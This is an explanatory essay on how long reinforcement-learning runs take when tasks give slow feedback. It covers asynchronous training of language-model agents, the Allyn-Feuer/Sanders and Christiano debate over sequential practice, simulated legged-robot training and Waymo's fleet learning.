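In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) ignore every token whose probability has changed too much since it was generated. In their maths experiments, they used a token only if the ratio of its new probability to its old one was between 0.7 and 6. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps of asynchronous training, but GRPO with this rule remained stable.

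They also replaced GRPO's groups. A group of eight answers can't enter training until the slowest is finished, and by then the other seven are old. Their method, SAO, generates one answer per problem and uses it as soon as it is complete. A second network predicts how well the model will do, as in PPO, and this replaces the comparison within a group. Training with SAO remained stable for about 1,000 steps, and the model scored 97.3% on problems from the 2025 AIME, compared with 93.5% for GRPO with the token rule. They also used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

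Li, Ling and colleagues reduce staleness by discarding surplus answers. If 500 answers are waiting and the target is 400, their system, PACE, aims to reject 20% of them. It chooses which to reject by adding the staleness each answer gained while waiting to a reduced penalty for the staleness it gained while being generated. That penalty depends on how much the model's probabilities for the text have changed. Without the reduction, PACE would mostly reject long answers, which often belong to hard problems.

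PACE raised accuracy to 41.3% on the maths problems and 47.9% with code, both slightly above synchronous training. On the six GPUs, a step took 28.2 seconds, two seconds more than without the filter. PACE matched the accuracy of synchronous training on the maths problems using 47% less GPU time, a smaller saving than the difference in step times suggests.

### Agents that use tools

During an episode, an agent alternates between thinking and acting. A software agent may read a file, change some code and run the tests, and each action must finish before the model can decide what to do next. Gao and colleagues report that software tasks typically take 30 to 50 rounds, and Hou and colleagues allowed up to 300.

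Gao and colleagues measured an average of 366 seconds per training step for software agents. Generating text took 54% of this time, learning 23%, and starting the environments 15%. Each environment was a separate software container, which the system had to download and launch. When some environments failed to start properly, the average rose to 513 seconds, and starting environments took 78% of the time spent collecting episodes. Generating tokens faster would have shortened those steps only slightly.

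Agents that must act in lockstep lose time waiting for the slowest one. Gao and colleagues gave every action an artificial delay, ten seconds on average, and compared agents that waited for the slowest action of each round with agents that continued independently. The independent agents completed a step 1.23 times as fast when the delays were nearly equal and 2.27 times as fast when they varied widely.

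Even with independent agents and asynchronous training, waiting can take up much of a large run. Alibaba used RollArt for a week to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 GPUs. The longest step took 1.5 hours. In every step, the longest answer was more than five times the average length, and the busiest agent took more than 40 times the average number of rounds. The learner spent up to 62% of a step waiting for enough completed episodes. Gao and colleagues estimate that eliminating this wait would have shortened training by 22%.

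These figures describe whole steps, not single episodes. DeepSeek's report indicates how long one attempt can last, although its figures come from tests rather than training. DeepSeek gave agents up to 12 hours for each task in ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, and up to 20 hours in FrontierSWE v2, a harder one.

If every step of a synchronous run had to wait for an eight-hour episode, 385 steps like those of the ByteDance run would take 128 days. With 20-hour episodes they would take 321 days, longer than Epoch AI's nine months. Allowing two updates per episode would cut this to about 160 days, so a run of a few hundred steps is practical even with episodes this long.

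Several copies of a model can also share the work within an episode. DeepSeek trained teams in which a lead agent assigns subtasks to others. It rewarded delegation and penalized the length of the longest chain of steps that had to happen in order. On ProgramBench, the teams' success rate rose from 14% after one hour to 30% after eight, while single agents' rose from 13% to 20%. DeepSeek describes these results as preliminary.

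## The dispute over tasks with slow feedback

A few hundred updates fit into a year even if each one waits for a 20-hour episode. Since 2023, there has been a dispute over whether a few hundred is enough for most human work, and whether AI can practise that work cheaply at all. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argued that skilled work takes decades of sequential practice, which extra copies can only partly shorten. Paul Christiano replied that parallel copies would shorten it easily. Sanders then accepted most of Christiano's arithmetic, but still expected a bottleneck because practice and scoring are expensive in the real world.

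### A hundred soufflés

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote the essay for a contest on the future of AI. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. To get it, they multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, each assuming that the earlier ones held, and arrived at 0.4%. One condition was that someone would find a way for AI to learn faster than people do. They gave this 40% and added that the figure might be too high. (Raising it to 100% would lift the overall forecast only to 1%, so most of their pessimism came from elsewhere.)

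They argued that people learn almost everything important by acting, seeing what happens and trying again. This starts with seeing and walking, and for complex professional work it continues for 20 to 30 years. If researchers built a system shortly before 2043 that learned exactly as well as a person but no faster, the first AI chemists and lawyers would appear around 2073. Faster chips wouldn't help, because each attempt takes time in the real world. An AI chef who bakes a hundred soufflés one at a time, improving the technique after each, needs as long as a human chef.

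Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did allow for several kinds of parallel learning. Developers could copy an AI with a high-school education and have the copies study every university subject at once. A chef could test many ratios of ingredients side by side, since no test depends on another's result. The two authors pictured a skill as a tree of smaller skills. Copies could explore many branches at the same time, but some branches are long and hard to shorten. Instruction by people would also be slow, for instance when a manager explains how to restock the shelves.

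They also listed three ways to avoid decades of practice. Developers could simulate the tasks, train on enormous records of people at work, or let many agents practise in the real world and update a shared model. The third applies OpenAI Five's method of pooling experience to physical work. Its weakness, they wrote, is that the agents might bake a hundred soufflés from one bad recipe before anyone corrects it. They expected some gain over a single learner but found it hard to know how large it would be.

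The critical-batch formula roughly estimates the size of this loss. If a lone chef needs 100 soufflés and the critical batch size is nine, the minimum number of rounds is ten.

| Kitchens | Rounds of baking | Soufflés baked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 20 | 180 |
| 100 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |

A hundred kitchens waste about a thousand soufflés but finish nine times faster. If every soufflé made it clear what to change, the critical batch size might be only one, and even 10,000 kitchens would then need 50 rounds. The formula describes gradient descent, not cooks, but it suggests that the gain from copies depends on how much can be learned from a single attempt. A system that learned as much from each attempt as a person does might gain less from copies than current systems do, but it would also need far fewer attempts.

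### Christiano's reply

Christiano doubted that sequential time was an obstacle. He argued that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and the forecast covered twenty. They learn to operate an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours because they already have related skills. AI systems would have even more to draw on, including simulated environments, shorter physical tasks and practice at predicting what experts do.

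His main argument was that developers can run tens of thousands of copies. He considered it very likely that 10,000 copies would cut the sequential time at least tenfold. A tenfold cut would turn 20 to 30 years into two or three, and in the soufflé example a critical batch size of only nine is enough to produce it. He added that human evolution provides no evidence that learning is hard to parallelise. Animals never had the option of pooling their experience in one brain, so their slow childhoods don't show that it is.

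Extrapolating from existing methods, he also estimated that training would need something like 10,000 episodes in sequence, with nearly all the computing spent on running huge numbers of episodes in parallel. For a one-hour task, that would take 417 days. He thought this estimate was cautious because he found it hard to construct a physical task that gives no useful feedback for an hour.

Christiano argued that research and development wouldn't even need parallel copies. If a person becomes a capable researcher after 20 years of experience, an AI that works at ten times human speed could become one in two. AI researchers could then help automate physical work. Learning this quickly requires fast environments as well as fast thinking. A model that writes 100 tokens a second already produces text about 19 times as fast as a person reads, but an experiment may run no faster for an AI than for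 a person. If thinking makes up 90% of the 20 years and becomes ten times as fast, but the rest doesn't speed up, learning takes 3.8 years. If thinking makes up half, it takes 11. Christiano assumed that most environments for software and hardware research could also run at least ten times as fast.

### Real interaction and costly rewards

Sanders agreed with nearly all of this. He wrote that if AI with human-like learning existed in 2023, sequential practice would not stop it from transforming the economy by 2043. Practice would matter more the later the AI arrived, and a system invented in 2038 would have only about four years left. He saw no insurmountable barrier and was open to an estimate above 40%, though he noted that Allyn-Feuer was more pessimistic.

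Sanders disputed that copies help when experience has to come from the real world. AlphaZero had an exact simulator and automatic scoring, but driving has neither. Simulated roads differ from real ones, so companies have to send out fleets to drive millions of miles. Scoring is expensive because test drivers and people who label recordings must judge what the car did, and learning from an actual collision is far more expensive. Companies had spent billions of dollars, and their cars were still learning more slowly than teenagers. Sanders also struggled to imagine how thousands of copies could learn to teach children to swim by trial and error.

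Christiano didn't find the example persuasive. He thought the problem with driverless cars was that nobody had algorithms that learn anywhere near as well as people. The forecast had already accounted for that problem under a separate condition, and he expected most things to work within two years of having such algorithms.

Their exchange combines two problems, slow attempts and expensive ones, and adding actors affects them differently. When each attempt is slow, even a run with thousands of actors has to wait for each round to finish. Expensive attempts don't stop thousands of actors from finishing a round quickly, but someone has to pay for thousands of kitchens or cars.

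### Updates multiplied by task length

The table shows how long a run takes if every update waits for complete new episodes and the learner's computation takes no time. The row with 385 updates uses the number of steps in ByteDance's run, and the last row uses Christiano's estimate.

| Updates | 1-hour task | 8-hour task | 1-week task | 30-day task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 days | 33 days | 1.9 years | 8 years |
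| 385 | 16 days | 128 days | 7.4 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 42 days | 333 days | 19 years | 82 years |
| 10,000 | 1.1 years | 9.1 years | 192 years | 821 years |

An AI chef that never stops can make a hundred one-hour soufflés, one after another, in about four days. The example shows that some practice is sequential, but four days is far less than 20 or 30 years. That span is 175,000 to 263,000 hours, so the essay's scenario amounts to about 20 times as many hour-long rounds as Christiano's.

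For tasks that last a working day, whether a training run fits within Epoch AI's nine-month limit depends on the number of updates. A run of 385 updates fits easily, but a run of 10,000 would take about twelve times the limit. If each task lasts a month, even 100 updates would exceed it.

But few runs have to wait for every episode to finish. The next table starts with 10,000 updates on an eight-hour task and changes one assumption at a time.

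| Change | Time needed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 years | |
| An update after every hour of work | 1.1 years | The learner can judge unfinished work |
| Up to ten updates while an episode runs | at least 11 months | The model can learn from answers ten updates old |
| Simulation at ten times real speed | 11 months | The simulator is accurate and the model keeps up |
| 9,615 updates on ten-minute tasks, then 385 on full ones | 6.4 months | Skills carry over from short tasks to long ones |

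*Feedback within the task* helped OpenAI Five, which learned from unfinished games. It works when the state of an unfinished job indicates how it will turn out. A cook can taste the mixture before baking, and a programmer can run tests before finishing the program. In other jobs the early signs mislead, as a soufflé that looks perfect in the oven may collapse on the table.

*Asynchronous learning* needs no intermediate score, but a limit of ten updates is higher than in most of the language-model experiments. With a limit of two, the eight-hour task would still take 4.6 years.

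*Transfer from shorter tasks* saves the most time here because it removes long episodes from most of the run. Its effect is also the hardest to predict, since nobody can calculate in advance how much of a long task a model will learn from short ones.

Simulation can make each episode faster and cheaper, but how well it works depends on the task. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that a simulator is only as good as its model of reality, which is a large part of what the AI is supposed to learn.

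Some of these changes can be combined. Updating after every simulated hour, in a simulator that runs ten times as fast as real time, reduces the 9.1 years to 42 days.

### Robots that learn to walk in minutes

Researchers have tried most of these methods on walking, which was also one of the essay's examples of slow progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that robots controlled by neural networks were struggling to shuffle across a room and that the best walking machines used hand-designed control programs.

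Trial and error on a real robot is possible but difficult. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught a real Minitaur, a small legged robot, to walk using a method designed to need few attempts. They wrote that extensive trial and error can damage such a robot, and that finding good training settings on it may be impractical.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) moved robots' practice into a simulator in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, using 4,096 simulated copies of the robot on a single GPU. After 1,500 rounds of collecting experience and learning from it, the robot could climb stairs and cross rough ground. Training took less than 20 minutes, and a version for flat ground took less than four.

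Each simulated robot contributed only 24 time steps per round, or 0.48 seconds of movement, although an episode could last 20 seconds. Over the whole run, each robot practised for 12 minutes, and all of them together for 34 days. If every round had lasted a full 20-second episode, each robot would have needed 8.3 hours of practice.

If the run took close to 20 minutes, each simulated robot moved at about 60% of real speed, much like the players in OpenAI Five's games. The simulator didn't have to run faster than real time, because it provided thousands of robots that cost almost nothing, never broke and returned to the start immediately after a fall.

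In principle, 4,096 real robots could have collected the same amount of practice in 12 minutes of walking, so learning to walk in the real world need not be slow. It would be expensive, because a laboratory would have to buy the robots, repair them, stand them up after every fall, and measure their speed and the ground beneath them precisely enough to compute the reward.

Rudin and colleagues also varied the number of actors from 128 to 16,384 while keeping the batch size and the number of rounds the same, an experiment that is missing for AlphaZero. With a batch of 98,304 time steps, 128 robots must each walk for 15 seconds per round, or 6.4 hours over the run. With 4,096 robots, each walks for 12 minutes over the run. Training time was almost inversely proportional to the number of robots up to about 4,000, then fell more slowly because the GPU was nearing its limit.

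Using too many robots made the policy worse. Because the batch size was fixed, adding robots shortened the stretch of movement each one contributed. Learning suffered when stretches were shorter than about half a second, because the learner couldn't connect actions to their consequences. Using too few robots also hurt slightly, probably because long stretches from a few robots contain many similar moments. Even a task with nearly instant feedback therefore needs stretches of some minimum length, but for walking that minimum is short enough that 1,500 rounds take minutes.

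The policy then controlled a real ANYmal, which walked up and down stairs. The robot's map of the terrain was less accurate than the simulated one, so the researchers limited its speed to 0.6 metres a second.

Humanoid robots are harder to control, but training them now takes a similar amount of time. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used one consumer GPU to train simulated humanoids to walk over rough ground. The simulator pushed the robots and varied their weight and the friction of the floor. This variety prepares a policy for a real robot, which won't exactly match any of the simulated ones. The researchers used their method on two models of real humanoid, one of which danced for more than two minutes.

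Some real-world testing still has to happen in sequence. Seo and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, find an error in the simulator, correct it and train again from the start. Each cycle depends on the one before. Faster training shortens one part of the cycle, but the tests on the robot still run in real time. The number of cycles is what matters here, and an engineer correcting a simulator needs far fewer cycles than a policy needs updates.

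By November 2026 the simulated part took less than a minute. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a humanoid to follow walking commands on rough terrain in 46 seconds with four H100 GPUs. Seo and colleagues' method took about nine and a half minutes to reach the same target on one H100. The new system needed an eighth as much experience from the ordinary simulator, because its policy also trains inside a neural network that has learned to predict the robot's movements. This network simulates 4,096 robots about 65 times as fast as the simulator.

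At this speed, the bottleneck is that each round consists of a long chain of small operations that must run in order, which a larger GPU hardly speeds up. In a second system, for copying recorded human movements, Bohlinger and Peters ran data collection and two kinds of learning at the same time on separate GPUs. Each part then worked with results one or two rounds old, and training needed only about 10% more rounds. Both systems have so far controlled only simulated robots.

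Walking suits this approach unusually well. A robot's loss of balance can be detected within a fraction of a second, and a program can compute the reward from the robot's speed and posture. But a rigid-body simulator doesn't reproduce how egg whites behave in an oven. Success at walking is therefore good evidence against the essay's doubts about walking, but only weak evidence about cooking.

### A fleet that shares its experience

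Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs the largest test of pooled learning in the physical world among these examples. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learning loops. In the inner loop, Waymo trains the driving policy in a simulator by reinforcement learning. In the outer loop, a program called the Critic searches recordings from the real cars for poor driving, and the company creates better alternatives for the policy to learn from. The company then tests the new version in the simulator and, after a safety review, installs it in the cars.

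This supports Sanders on simulation. Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million real driverless miles and billions of simulated ones, so the company simulates at least ten miles for every real mile. Yet it also wrote that there is "simply no substitute" for real driverless experience, because simulation and human test drivers can't reproduce every situation the cars meet. (A company with more such miles than its rivals has a reason to stress their value, but it also pays for them.)

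Sanders's point about expensive scoring is weaker now because the Critic does part of the work that human reviewers used to do and can go through far more recordings. People still help the cars when they get stuck. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted about four remote-assistance stops for every 100 rides in Waymo's reports to the state regulator.

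Waymo's cars have improved a great deal since the essay, which said that the company had worked for 14 years without reaching human-level performance. In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven 270 million driverless miles by the end of June, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The comparison is Waymo's own and covers five metropolitan areas, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

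Waymo's paid rides also rose, from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026 with about 3,000 cars, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report. *自动驾驶，还没有赢家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 新浪网, reported that in November Waymo was operating in 15 cities and Tesla was extending its own robotaxi service to Miami. Waymo was still providing just over 500,000 rides a week, so its growth had slowed.

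Self-driving cars have hardly changed the job market yet. Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week, or 26 million a year. Liberal.gr puts Uber's total for 2025 at about 13.5 billion trips, about 500 times as many. There are about 8,000 robotaxis worldwide, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*.

The mileage of Waymo's fleet suggests that sequential practice did not cause the long delay. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, one car driving day and night would need about 1,500 years to cover 270 million miles, while a fleet of 3,000 would need six months. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California alone between July and September 2026, or about 360,000 a day. Waymo equates 270 million miles with about 300 human lifetimes of driving, so by its measure the California fleet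 gains 40% of a lifetime every day.

Driving the miles therefore didn't have to take 17 years. Every car drives in real time, but Waymo gained experience faster by adding cars, as OpenAI Five did by adding games. Waymo couldn't add cars freely at the start, because an unsafe policy can't practise on public roads without a person ready to take over. The company first had to develop a policy good enough to collect large amounts of experience by itself. This part of the delay fits Christiano's diagnosis that the algorithms were the problem at least as well as it fits the idea of a long chain of practice.

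The outer loop does have a sequential part. Engineers can't learn how an improved version drives until they have tested and installed it, and more cars don't make a safety review faster. Problems can also stop a whole fleet at once, as when Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026. Delays like this make each round longer but don't change the number of miles driven per day.

Sanders's comparison with teenagers still holds. A person learns to drive in tens of hours, whereas Waymo's policy has had hundreds of lifetimes of driving. The policy learns poorly from each mile, but the fleet makes up for this by driving an enormous number of them. Waymo can afford to do so because it sells rides while it collects the miles.

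### How the claims have fared

The year 2043 is still far off, so the forecast itself remains open. Several of the claims behind it are easier to judge.

Christiano's figure of 10,000 sequential episodes looks conservative. The table shows how many episodes each actor completed in sequence in the runs described so far, assuming that every worker or processor ran one episode at a time.

| Run | Length of an episode by the clock | Successive episodes per actor |
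|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, walking | about half a minute | about 36 |
| ELF OpenGo, to superhuman level | 74 minutes | 175 |
| OpenAI's Rerun | 90 minutes | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Five | 90 minutes | 2,900 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 3.7 seconds | 8,800 |

(The first row assumes that no episode ended early. A robot that falls starts a new one, so the true number is higher.)

None of these runs took more than 10,000 successive games, and the developers weren't trying to keep the number low. Even AlphaZero's 8,800 would have taken only about a year at an hour per game. Several of the runs made far more than 10,000 updates, but they didn't have to finish a game before each one. Training a skilled player therefore took far less than 20 years of successive attempts.

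In their essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited AlphaZero and AlphaStar as successes of sequential reinforcement learning. Both programs learned from earlier practice, but they played thousands of games at once. They are better examples of the shared learning that the essay considered uncertain.

All five runs used simulators and automatic scoring, the two conditions Sanders named. The runs are evidence about how many rounds a learner needs, but they don't show that anyone can pay for thousands of parallel attempts at a task involving real materials or real people.

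Language models are the strongest evidence against the essay's argument about decades of practice. As of late 2026, agents built on them often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and no agent spent 20 years acquiring the skill. The models learned first from existing text, which requires no practice, and then from reinforcement learning runs that can be as short as a few hundred steps.

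This is close to the second route on the essay's list, in which training on large records of human work produces a generally educated system that then learns advanced tasks quickly. The essay expressed doubt that this route would succeed in time, because game-playing programs learned more from playing themselves than from records of human games. Language models combine the two methods. Training on the records removes the need for most of the practice, and reinforcement learning improves on what the records contain.

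Software is again a favourable case, since tests can score much of the work automatically and a container can substitute for a real computer. The success therefore supports Christiano's view that sequential time isn't a general barrier, but it is little evidence against Sanders's concern about physical and social tasks.

Christiano's argument about research at ten times human speed is harder to assess. Models do think and write faster than people, but developers produced capable research assistants by using text and many copies, rather than by giving one fast copy two years of experience. The argument from speed alone has therefore had no real test.

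The tasks most in doubt are those where feedback comes from people and takes weeks or months. Sanders's example was a chief executive. Companies rarely appoint one with less than two years of experience, however intelligent the candidate, because the job depends on relationships and judgement built up over a career. If an AI had to learn such work from month-long episodes, 385 updates would take 32 years, and running more copies would shorten that only if it reduced the number of updates.

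But a person doesn't learn the job that way either. Twenty years is only 240 months, fewer than the number of updates in ByteDance's run. Human executives rely mostly on what they learned from shorter tasks and from other people's experience. An AI that did the same might need only a few rounds of the slowest kind of practice. Sanders himself saw a similar route for the swimming instructor. Copies could first become excellent at AI research, then at many other tasks, and then apply that understanding to teaching children, without practising on them.
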